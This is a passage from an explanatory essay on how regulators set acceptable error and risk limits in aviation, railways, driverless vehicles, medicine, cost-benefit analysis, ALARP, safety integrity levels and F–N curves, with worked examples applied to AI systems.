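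For learned components, EASA wants "learning assurance", which its *MLEAP Final Report* describes as an adaptation of development assurance. Much of the scrutiny moves from the code to the data. A developer has to define the conditions in which the component must work, such as a range of weather and runway types. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that this definition then guides which training data the developer collects. A runway detector trained only on dry, sunlit runways could score well on similar test pictures, but its developer would have no basis for using it in snow.

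The evidence EASA requires also depends on how much people rely on the AI's output. If staff independently check everything an AI tool produces, the tool may not need approval. In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". The FAA also intends to apply its existing safety requirements to AI. Both agencies are keeping their safety targets but changing what evidence they accept.

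### Railways

European railways use the same one-in-a-billion figure, but for a different purpose. Under the EU's common safety method for assessing risk (Regulation 402/2013, amended in 2015), the design target depends on how bad an accident the failure could directly cause. The target is one failure per billion operating hours if the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, and one per 10 million hours if it would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

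Once a manufacturer shows that its railway equipment meets the EU target, it does not have to reduce that risk any further. The targets are also the strictest that one EU country may demand before recognising equipment approved in another. The FAA, by contrast, treats its figure as necessary but sometimes not enough. Because the EU set its targets partly to help companies sell signalling equipment across borders, they could be a poor guide to how much safety the public wants.

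The targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, including programmable ones, but not to purely mechanical parts or a country's whole railway. As in aviation, manufacturers control design mistakes through quality and safety processes.

A second railway rule, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the passenger. It appears in the European standard EN 50126 and has its roots in Germany. The standard takes the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children aged 5 to 15, as 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system should not add noticeably to this. Because a person may be exposed to as many as 20 technical systems, each gets a twentieth of the rate:

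2 in 10,000 ÷ 20 = 1 in 100,000 deaths per person per year

The allowance is lower still for systems that could kill 100 or more people at once.

Engineers then have to turn this yearly figure into an hourly one, which depends on how long people travel. Someone who spends 500 hours a year on trains could face a risk of 1 in 50 million per hour. If they spent only 50 hours, the hourly risk could be ten times higher for the same yearly risk.

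The rule gives every passenger the same protection, and a regulator can apply it to a technology with no accident record. But it depends on facts that have little to do with railways. Largely because of better medicine and safer roads, fewer than 1 in 10,000 European children of that age now die each year, so an updated calculation would at least halve the limit. The number 20 is also a convention. France has traditionally avoided these problems by comparing a new railway system with the one it replaces and requiring it to be "globally at least as good".

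### Driverless vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires manufacturers to set their own acceptance criteria, taking account of accident data, competent and careful human driving, and the state of the technology. It gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on EU accidents involving cars, buses, coaches and lorries. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

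Britain has not set a numerical limit. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and for the roads to be safer overall than they would be without such vehicles.

Careful and competent drivers are safer than the average driver, since accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A vehicle that only matched the average crash rate should therefore fail the British standard. But nobody keeps separate accident records for careful and competent drivers, so officials will have to define the comparison before they can apply it.

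UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Guidance attached to it describes a model driver for cases such as another car cutting in. The automated system should avoid any collision that the model driver would have avoided. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, then brakes hard. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow.

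This turns a vague legal phrase into something engineers can test, but only for situations that someone has modeled. UN negotiators have since drafted rules for automated driving in general, for adoption in 2026. These give more weight to the manufacturer's "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, and to audits of how the company manages safety.

### Why the limits differ

The aviation limit is 100 times lower than the EU's figure for automated vehicles, but it is the share allowed for one failure condition, while the EU figure is a total. The original total for aircraft systems was one severe accident per 10 million hours, and the EU suggests one death per 10 million hours for automated vehicles. If an air accident killed everyone on board, a passenger's chance of dying per hour would be about the same under both totals.

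The figure for driverless cars also has to cover the mistakes a driver would have made. Concorde's regulators allotted only a tenth of the accidents to aircraft systems and counted pilots' mistakes among the other nine-tenths.

Aviation will face the same question if EASA's Level 3 systems take over decisions that pilots now make. Errors in those decisions would become system failures instead of pilot errors, and a regulator would have to decide whether they must fit within the tenth of the total risk allotted to systems. A rule that AI must not make flying less safe doesn't settle this, because it limits the total risk but doesn't divide it between pilots and systems.

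Past safety records explain another part of the difference. Aviation and EU road regulators both began with existing accident rates, which gives a safer industry a stricter limit. Drivers in Britain cover about 330 billion miles a year, or 11 billion hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. The EU figure of one death per 10 million hours would therefore mean about 1,100 deaths a year. That would be an improvement on the roughly 1,600 people who currently die on British roads each year, but hardly anyone would tolerate 1,100 deaths a year from a new form of public transport. Minimum endogenous mortality, the railway rule, is not based on past transport accidents and can give a very different limit. At the EU figure, someone who spent 500 hours a year in a vehicle would have a yearly risk of death of up to 1 in 20,000, depending on how many of those killed were outside the vehicle. That is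 up to five times the risk the railway rule allows.

Regulators also care about who is exposed. The FAA describes a "safety continuum" in which society expects the most of scheduled passenger flights and less of experimental aircraft and small drones. It suggests that fairly light development assurance may be enough for a system that could make a small drone fall out of control, although the same loss of control would be catastrophic in an airliner. Airline and train passengers can do nothing about a fault, and a single accident may kill hundreds of them. Road accidents usually kill one or two people, but some of the victims are pedestrians or cyclists who never chose to travel in an automated vehicle. The EU's figure counts their deaths the same way as passengers' deaths.

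The limits also depend on what engineers can achieve. Railway signalling can be designed to stop the train when it detects a fault, so very low rates of dangerous failure are realistic. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but it can carry spare hydraulics and computers. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era values because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record. An automated car can often pull over, but stopping in a fast lane is dangerous. The car also has to predict what children, cyclists and other drivers will do, and a second computer is little help if it makes the same wrong prediction.

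## One formula for every use: weighing the costs of errors

Medicine and transport have different error limits partly because their mistakes do different amounts of damage. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a formula for deriving a limit from that damage. It compares the average loss from acting with the average loss from not acting, and the right choice is the one with the smaller loss. The formula applies to any field, so a bank could use it to decide when to block card payments and a hospital could use it to decide when to order scans.

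### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a doctor believes that a patient has a disease with probability p, and has to decide whether to treat. Call the cost of treating a healthy patient C_FP (for false positive) and the cost of leaving a sick one untreated C_FN (for false negative). Right decisions cost nothing. If the doctor treats, there is a 1 − p chance that the patient was healthy, so the average cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the doctor does nothing, the average cost is p × C_FN. Treatment is cheaper when

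(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

or, after rearranging,

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the doctor should treat even a patient with only a 3% chance of being ill. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and if false alarms are worse, it is higher. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

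The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this reasoning to medicine in a 1975 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In 1980 they extended it to cases where the doctor can order an imperfect test before deciding. The test is worth doing only when the disease is neither very unlikely nor very likely. If it is very unlikely, the doctor should neither test nor treat, because nearly all positive results would be false alarms. If it is very likely, the doctor should treat without testing, because too many negative results would be wrong.

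*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the same threshold rule for machine learning. Standard learning methods try to get as many answers right as possible, which amounts to using a 50% threshold whatever the mistakes cost. Elkan recommended training the model in the usual way to estimate probabilities, then applying the cost threshold to them. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

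In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment, and earns 2% if it approves a genuine one. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 40%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. So the right threshold can change from one decision to the next, even within a single system.

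Elkan also showed how easily people measure costs inconsistently. A well-known set of German loan data came with a table that assigned a cost of 5 units to lending to someone who defaulted, 1 unit to turning away a good customer, and nothing to a correct decision. The table counted the profit lost by turning away a good customer but left out the profit earned on a repaid loan. By this table, a bank that made one of each of the four possible decisions did 6 units worse than a bank with four repaid loans, but the real difference is 8. The mistake distorts the totals but doesn't change any single lending decision, because either way the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is above 1/6.

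The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Elkan noted that one common type of classifier tends to give estimates too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks cases in the right order. If the threshold is 2% and a model estimates a 1% risk for patients whose true risk is 4%, the doctor will wrongly send them home. Elkan proposed finding by experiment which score matches the intended threshold.

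The formula also works in reverse, giving the relative costs that an existing limit implies. Emergency doctors who send chest-pain patients home when their risk of a heart attack is 1% or less are acting as if a missed heart attack were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital stay. Raising the limit to 2% roughly halves that ratio, to 49.

### The same classifier in two places

Suppose an AI classifier has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 50. The table compares a place where 1% of people are ill with one where 30% are.

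| Per 1,000 people | 1% base rate | 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 10 | 300 |
| Cases the classifier misses | 1 | 30 |
| False alarms | 99 | 70 |
| Cost of following the classifier | 149 | 1,570 |
| Cost of never acting | 500 | 15,000 |
| Cost of always acting | 990 | 700 |

The classifier's error rate is 10% at both base rates. When the base rate is 1%, following the classifier costs far less than the other options, but when it is 30%, following the classifier costs more than twice as much as treating everyone.

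The difference comes from the people whom the classifier clears. At a 1% base rate, about 1 in 900 of them is ill, which is far below the 2% threshold, so the doctor is right not to treat them. At a 30% base rate, about 1 in 22 is ill, which is above the threshold. The doctor should then treat everyone, and relying on the classifier will do harm.

With these costs, the classifier beats both alternatives when between about 0.2% and 15% of people are ill. This is Pauker and Kassirer's middle range, in which a test is worth doing. The same formula and costs would also give a regulator very different minimum sensitivities in the two places. If specificity stayed at 90%, the classifier would have to catch about 96% of cases to beat treating everyone at the 30% base rate, but only about 20% to beat doing nothing at the 1% base rate.

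The hospital with more sick patients might still be able to use the classifier. If the model gives each patient a probability instead of a yes or no, the hospital can lower the cut-off and accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

When a model moves to a place with a different base rate, its probabilities need correcting too. Elkan proved a formula for this, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose a model trained in a clinic where 30% of patients were ill gives someone a 10% chance of being ill, or odds of 1 to 9. In a screening programme where 1% are ill, the overall odds of illness are about 42 times lower. Dividing the person's odds by 42 gives about 1 to 380, or 0.26%. With a 2% treatment threshold, the clinic should treat this person and the screening programme should not. The formula assumes that only the base rate has changed, so that sick people have the same mix of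 characteristics in both places, and so do healthy people. This often isn't true, because screening tends to find earlier and milder disease.

### Comparing tools when people disagree about the costs

An obvious objection is that nobody agrees on the costs. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin published a partial answer in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). They scored a prediction model by its net benefit:

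net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people and t is the threshold probability. The last factor is the weight of a false alarm relative to a caught case. At a threshold of 1/51 it equals 1/50, so 50 false alarms cancel out one caught case.

In the 1% example, the classifier catches 9 cases per 1,000 people and raises 99 false alarms, so its net benefit is 9 − 99/50, or about 7 per 1,000. This is as good as finding seven of the ten cases with no false alarms. Treating everyone has a net benefit of −9.8 per 1,000, and treating nobody has a net benefit of 0.

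A decision curve shows the net benefit at every threshold, with one line for the model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. Readers can find the threshold that matches how bad they think a miss is compared with a false alarm, and see which line is highest there. In the 1% example, the classifier has the highest net benefit for anyone who thinks a miss is between 11 and 891 times as bad as a false alarm, so doctors who disagree about whether the ratio is 20 or 200 can still agree to use it.

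At a 30% base rate, using the classifier is better than treating everyone only if a miss is less than 21 times as bad as a false alarm. A doctor who puts the ratio at 10 would use the classifier, and one who puts it at 50 would treat everyone, so they can't avoid arguing about how much worse a miss is. Setting an error limit instead wouldn't avoid the argument, because every limit implies a ratio, as the 1% convention for chest pain does.

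### Putting a price on a death

If a mistake can kill, the formula needs a cost for a death in the same units as everything else. Governments use the value of a statistical life, the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives an example. If people will pay an average of $10 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 of them would together pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $1 million, although nobody has put a price on their own life. Economists estimate it from surveys and from people's choices, such as whether they take a safer job or buy a safer car.

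The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for transport analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and rises with prices and real incomes.

The British equivalent is called the value of a prevented fatality. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, which uses 2023 prices despite its title, lists an average of £2.41 million per road death in Great Britain, roughly a quarter of the American figure. For fatal collisions, about two-thirds of the casualty costs are for pain, grief and suffering, and nearly all the rest is for lost output.

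The gap between the American and British values can change which error rate the formula supports. Suppose a hospital AI system makes a million recommendations a year, and one in every 500 of its errors kills a patient. An upgrade would cut the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, preventing 1,000 errors and two deaths a year. Preventing those deaths is worth $28.4 million at the American transport value and about £4.8 million at the British one. If the upgrade costs $20 million a year (about £15 million), it is worth buying in the US but not in Britain. If the system made half as many recommendations, the upgrade wouldn't be worth buying in either country.

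The ALARP principle in British safety law generally requires companies to spend beyond this break-even point. Values can also differ within one government, and actual spending per life saved varies even more. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework that would let departments keep their own estimation methods but make consistent decisions.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising its own proposals, describes the value of a prevented fatality as the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. According to the guide, leaving this value out of an appraisal would in effect treat human safety as worth nothing. Officials should put a price on effects where they can, count those they can't price, and describe the rest in words. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* adds that a proposal whose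 priced benefits fall short of its costs isn't automatically poor value for money.

The method works best for small, familiar risks spread over many people. It is much harder to defend for human extinction, because nobody can infer the value of preventing extinction from what people pay for safety products such as bike helmets.

### What happens when a cost is left out

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules would prevent. In its January 2026 final rule on pollution from new gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 [fine particles] and ozone", two of the most harmful air pollutants, until it had more confidence in its models. The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision because they depended on uncertain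 estimates of how many people die at each level of pollution, and sometimes on national averages that ignored local weather and how many people lived nearby.

The rule the EPA first proposed would have cost $166 million and brought net benefits of up to $340 million, partly through better health, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. The final version relaxes the limits for some turbines. The EPA estimates that it will save between $34 million and $87 million overall by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. The agency acknowledges that the looser limits will mean more nitrogen oxide pollution from those turbines, but there is no dollar figure for that harm, so it counts as zero in the total.

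Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for its health estimates for decades, and that scientific reviewers had repeatedly supported its methods. They also point out that the costs to industry are uncertain, yet the EPA still put dollar figures on them. Hubbell used to lead the EPA group that estimated these benefits, and so is partly defending past work, but the point about costs is a good one. The agency is right that a single figure can mislead people, but it could have published a range instead.

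The decision covers only two pollutants, not every use of the value of a statistical life. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would "still be considering lives saved when setting pollution limits" (ABC News, 2026). But according to the EPA's own analysis, these two pollutants accounted for most, if not all, of the priced benefits of many air rules.

The omission makes a large difference. In September 2026 the EPA rolled back greenhouse gas limits for power plants, which also affects how much ordinary air pollution the plants produce. *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, from Resources for the Future, where Hubbell and Krupnick work, estimates that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than double the EPA's estimated savings. By that estimate, leaving out the value of health makes a net loss look like a gain. An AI company that calculated its own acceptable error rate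 could likewise get a convenient answer by leaving out the harms that were hardest to measure.

### Who bears the errors

Even an accurate total does not show who is harmed by the errors. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) imagine a court choosing between three tools that predict whether defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Tool A is fairly accurate overall but more likely to overestimate the risk from Black and male defendants. Tool B spreads its errors evenly but makes slightly more of them. Tool C is as accurate as A and spreads its errors as evenly as B, but uses much more sensitive personal data.

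Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. Tool A wrongly labels 50 people dangerous in the first group and 150 in the second, while Tool B wrongly labels 110 in each. That makes 200 false alarms for A and 220 for B. If every false alarm counts equally, the formula favours A, although under A people in the second group are three times as likely to suffer a false alarm as people in the first.

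Defenders of the formula can change the weight given to each error. If a false alarm in the second group counts for more than 1.5 times as much as one in the first, the formula favors Tool B. Or the court could set a maximum false alarm rate for each group and use the formula to choose among the tools that meet it. Both methods work, but the court has to base the weights or the maximum on its own view of fairness, because the formula doesn't determine either. Bambauer and Zarsky would accept a tool as "fair enough" if its developers made such trade-offs deliberately and the law set no clear priority. This would encourage developers to think about the weights, but developers would still choose them, and defendants would have no say.

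Some unequal errors don't involve a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a medical algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had often gone without treatment, for financial and other reasons, so they looked healthier than they were. A better measure of illness could make such a tool both fairer and more accurate.

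Pricing deaths raises a similar problem between rich and poor, because richer people can pay more for safety and so the value of a statistical life rises with income. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026), in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, conclude that analysts must also show how the benefits and costs are distributed across populations. Otherwise, a company selling the same medical chatbot in a rich country and a poor one could use the formula to justify spending less to prevent a death in the poor one.

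### Whether rights can be traded

Some critics object to adding up harms across people at all. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under equipment at a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon argued that the viewers' enjoyment can't justify leaving him there, however many are watching. Under the cost formula, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. The formula could also justify a fraud detector that saved millions of customers a few cents each but ruined a few innocent people.

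One reply is that Jones is already in pain, while someone who uses an AI system usually faces a small chance of harm and gets something in return. People accept small risks for small benefits all the time, for example when they drive to a restaurant. Courts also accept a risk of grave mistakes, since they would convict almost nobody if they required certainty. The reply is much weaker when the people exposed to the errors get nothing from the system, such as people a fraud detector wrongly accuses.

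Another difficulty is that people may be entitled to more than a favourable probability. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. A spectator picked at random is 50.1% likely not to have paid. Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, which is the formula's 50% threshold for equally bad mistakes, so the organisers could win a case against every spectator, including the 499 who had paid. Most people think this would be unjust, because there is no evidence against any particular spectator. A stricter threshold wouldn't fix it, since the case would seem just as unfair if 990 of the 1,000 had not paid. The same worry applies to AI systems that judge people by how similar people have behaved.

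A legislature could respond by banning some uses, requiring evidence about the individual and a right of appeal for others, and letting the formula set thresholds only for the rest. Appeals would also reduce the harm from false accusations, because officials would reverse some of them, and this would lower the threshold for acting. But legislators who regard an appeal as a right would keep it even if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

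## One framework for every hazard: ALARP and societal risk curves

Unlike the cost-of-errors formula, the ALARP rule in British safety law requires companies to spend more on a precaution than the harm it prevents is worth, up to a point. HSE also sets upper limits on risk, and an activity's benefits can't normally justify exceeding them. ALARP covers chemical plants, railways, farms and offices, so it is probably the best-tested example of one rule for many fields.

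### From a coal mine to a general rule

In the 1940s part of an underground roadway in a British mine collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to keep the roof and sides of such roads secure. The legal charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains that an owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that preventing the failure had not been "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board argued that propping up every road in every mine would cost too much. The court replied that only some roads needed props.

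In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith said that an owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it, and could decline a precaution only if there was a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". This favours safety because a precaution is still compulsory when the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk, and because the owner has to prove the gross disproportion.

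The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 extended the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" to employers in general. The European Commission later argued that EU law gave employers an absolute duty to keep workers safe, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case against Britain in 2007.

Numerical limits came later, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, which it did for nuclear power in a 1988 document. A 2001 document extended the approach to other industries. More than 150 people and organisations commented on a draft, and according to HSE, they accepted the framework as universally applicable and identified no field where its limits would cause difficulties.

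### Three regions

HSE sorts risks into three regions, using the yearly chance that an activity kills a particular person:

- Unacceptable: above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public whom others expose to the risk for society's wider benefit. HSE would normally rule out the activity unless the company can reduce the risk.
- Tolerable: between those limits and 1 in a million. The company must keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time.
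- Broadly acceptable: below 1 in a million. HSE doesn't usually ask for more, although the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

Averaged over a lifetime, a person's risk of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100 a year. An additional risk of 1 in a million a year increases that by one ten-thousandth.

HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died in accidents at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Construction was still a dangerous industry, and the pressure to make it safer came from the duty to reduce risks further. An AI regulator that copied only HSE's limits would be copying the part of the framework that has the least effect on safety.

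HSE calculates the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, such as someone who works 40 hours a week in the same job. Otherwise, a company could keep each worker's risk low by regularly dismissing people and hiring replacements. For an AI system, the equivalent might be a patient who relies on a medical chatbot for every health problem, even if the average user asks it one question a year.

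A low average risk doesn't always rule out regulatory action either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, a risk in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action against landlords who put their tenants at greater risk by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks.

### How much is too much to spend?

The hospital AI upgrade that was not worth buying in Britain would cost about £15 million a year and prevent deaths valued at about £4.8 million. Under ALARP, the hospital has to ask whether a cost 3.1 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate.

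HSE has never fixed the multiple that counts as gross, and it expects the bias towards safety to depend on the circumstances. British engineers often use multiples from about 2 for small risks to about 10 for large ones, figures that date from evidence at the Sizewell B inquiry. At a multiple of 2, the hospital would have to spend up to £9.6 million, so it could refuse the upgrade. At 10, the limit would rise to £48 million, and the hospital would have to buy the upgrade.

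The multiple usually falls as the risk falls. The safety consultancy Risktec describes a version of the framework in which a company near the top of the tolerable region may refuse a precaution only if it is impracticable or its cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Near the bottom, the company may refuse if the cost exceeds the improvement. The paper *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve the apparent conflict between gross disproportion and conventional cost-benefit analysis, which would never require a precaution that costs more than it is worth.

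HSE illustrates the test with two examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same amount to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people would obviously be proportionate. But the second judgment depends on how likely the explosion is. At £2.41 million per death, 150 deaths come to about £360 million, so the precaution is worth its cost if it removes a risk of explosion of at least 1 in 360 over the plant's life. With a multiple of 10, the company would have to pay if the risk was above about 1 in 3,600. If the risk was 1 in a million, the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

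Most companies never do these calculations. HSE first expects them to follow established good practice, such as fitting a guard to a machine with moving parts, whatever their own estimate of the risk. It assumes that the people who agreed on the practice correctly weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. HSE also does not consider a company's ability to pay when it weighs the cost of a precaution, so a company can't use a lack of money as a reason to leave one out.

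The framework can also set stricter limits for new projects than for existing ones. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if the risk to a hypothetical resident is above 10 in a million a year, although its limit for people already living nearby is ten times higher. Refusing planning permission costs much less than making the plant safer once people live there. The same reasoning would support stricter limits on an AI system before its release than after thousands of businesses depend on it.

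### From a tolerable risk to a failure rate

Engineers can work backwards from a tolerable risk to the failure rate that a safety device must achieve. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, groups these failure rates into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a device that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the levels are:

| Level | Chance that the device fails when needed |
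|---|---|
| SIL 1 | between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises dangerously once every ten years, and the reactor bursts unless something shuts it down. A particular worker is nearby 10% of the time, and a burst would kill them half the time. Without a safety device, their yearly risk of death is

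1/10 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 in 200

which is five times HSE's upper limit for workers. The company wants the worker's total risk from all hazards to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. It counts ten hazards and allows each a tenth of the total, or 1 in 100,000. To bring 1 in 200 down to 1 in 100,000, the shut-off device must fail no more than once in 500 demands.

That falls within SIL 2, but not every SIL 2 device would be good enough. A device at the weaker end of the range fails once in 100 demands, which would leave the worker with five times the intended risk.

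Once the company has met its target, ALARP requires it to consider going further. A device that failed once in 5,000 demands would cut the worker's risk from 10 in a million a year to 1 in a million. Over 30 years, this would prevent 0.00027 deaths, a benefit worth about £650. Even if the company had to pay up to 10 times the benefit, it could refuse to spend more than about £6,500 extra on the device. If a burst would put 20 workers in the same danger, the limit would be £130,000.

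An AI system could do the same job by watching the sensors and shutting down the reactor, but it would need a sensitivity of at least 99.8%. If the pressure rose dangerously only once a century, 98% would be enough. The framework can therefore set different error limits for the same AI system, depending on how often people need it to work. The framework is less useful for limiting false alarms, which here stop production without hurting anyone. The company would have to use the cost-of-errors formula for those.

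As in aviation, it's harder to show that software meets such a figure, so IEC 61508 specifies how engineers should develop and check it at each level. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above.

Companies can also go wrong before they reach the device, when they set the risk target. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, criticise industry for turning HSE's 2001 figures into targets. HSE had warned that the figures were guidelines and that it wrote the document to explain its own decisions, not to tell companies what to do. A company would make a similar mistake if it took the tenfold split between hazards in my example above as an official rule.

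### Curves for disasters

To draw the F–N curve that regulators use for societal risk, engineers list the possible accidents with the yearly frequency and number of deaths for each. Then, for every N, they add up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least N people. Suppose a plant has one possible accident that kills 10 people, expected 50 times in a million years, and another that kills 100, expected twice in a million years. The curve is at 52 per million years for 10 or more deaths, because both accidents kill at least 10 people, and it drops to 2 per million years from 11 to 100 deaths.

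Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the value by ten. A regulator can then draw a straight line on the graph and reject any plant whose curve rises above it. The line's slope sets how much rarer larger accidents must be. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, so every point on the line represents the same average number of deaths a year, as Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines*. With a slope of −2, the larger accident must be 100 times rarer, so the regulator accepts fewer deaths a year on average from larger accidents.

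HSE has published only one point for Britain: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Engineers often draw a line with a slope of −1 through that point, which gives a limit of 0.01/N. This line is a convention, and HSE refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend its point to other numbers of deaths. The Netherlands has used a steeper line for hazardous sites, 0.001/N², as a guide value that officials could exceed if they gave reasons.

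The example plant passes one and fails the other:

| Accidents per million years | Plant | UK point with slope −1 | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing 10 or more people | 52 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Killing 100 or more people | 2 | 100 | 0.1 |

It is inside the British limit by a factor of 19 for the smaller accidents and 50 for the larger ones, but it exceeds the Dutch limit by a factor of about 5 for the smaller accidents and 20 for the larger ones.

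The slope explains only part of the disagreement, because the Dutch line is also much lower to begin with. A line with the Dutch slope through the British point would allow 50 accidents per million years that kill 100 or more people, and the plant would still pass easily. The choice of slope matters more as accidents get larger. For accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, a line through the British point allows 10 per million years with a slope of −1 and 0.5 with a slope of −2. This makes the slope convention a weak basis for limits on global catastrophes, which lie much further from the only point that HSE published.

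That point came from a decision about the oil, gas and chemical installations around Canvey Island, on the Thames. Officials studied their risks in the 1970s and 1980s, Parliament discussed the reports, and after some improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE says that the resulting limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It may not suit AI systems either, since they differ from refineries at least as much as stadiums do.

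### The case against F–N limits

*What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) argues that F–N limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Two hypothetical plants judged by the British line, which has a slope of −1, illustrate the second problem. Plant A has one possible accident, which kills 100 people and happens 120 times in a million years. The limit for accidents that large is 100 times in a million years, so the plant fails. Plant B has three possible accidents. In a million years, 100 people die together 100 times, 10 people die together 900 times, and one person dies 9,000 times. Its curve touches the line at 1, 10 and 100 deaths but never crosses it, so the plant passes. Yet Plant A kills 12,000 people on average in a million years, and Plant B kills 28,000. The regulator would close the safer plant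 because the test depends only on whether the curve crosses the line at some point, not on the total number of deaths.

Societal risk limits can also give inconsistent results. Suppose the limits per million years are 1,000 accidents that kill 10 or more people and 100 accidents that kill 100 or more. A company has two designs for a plant. Over a million years, design X would have 1,500 accidents that each kill 10 people, and design Y would have 150 that each kill 100. Both designs fail. But if the company tosses a coin to decide which to build, the expected number of accidents before the toss is 825 that kill 10 or more people (halfway between 1,500 and 150) and 75 that kill 100 or more. Both numbers are within the limits, so the plan to toss a coin passes, even though the company would fail whichever way the coin landed.

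The same thing can happen without a coin toss, when nobody knows which of two faults a system has. A regulator therefore could not always avoid it by insisting on seeing the final design. If an AI system were equally likely to have fault X or fault Y, with the same frequencies as the two designs, the regulator would approve it, then have to withdraw approval after an inspection, whichever fault the inspectors found.

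Evans and Verlander would instead have regulators minimise the expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. This avoids the problem, since the average of two amounts of harm is never lower than both. It can also give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Designs X and Y both kill an average of 15,000 people over a million years. A regulator who thought that 100 deaths in one accident were twice as bad as 100 separate deaths would count Y as twice as harmful as X.

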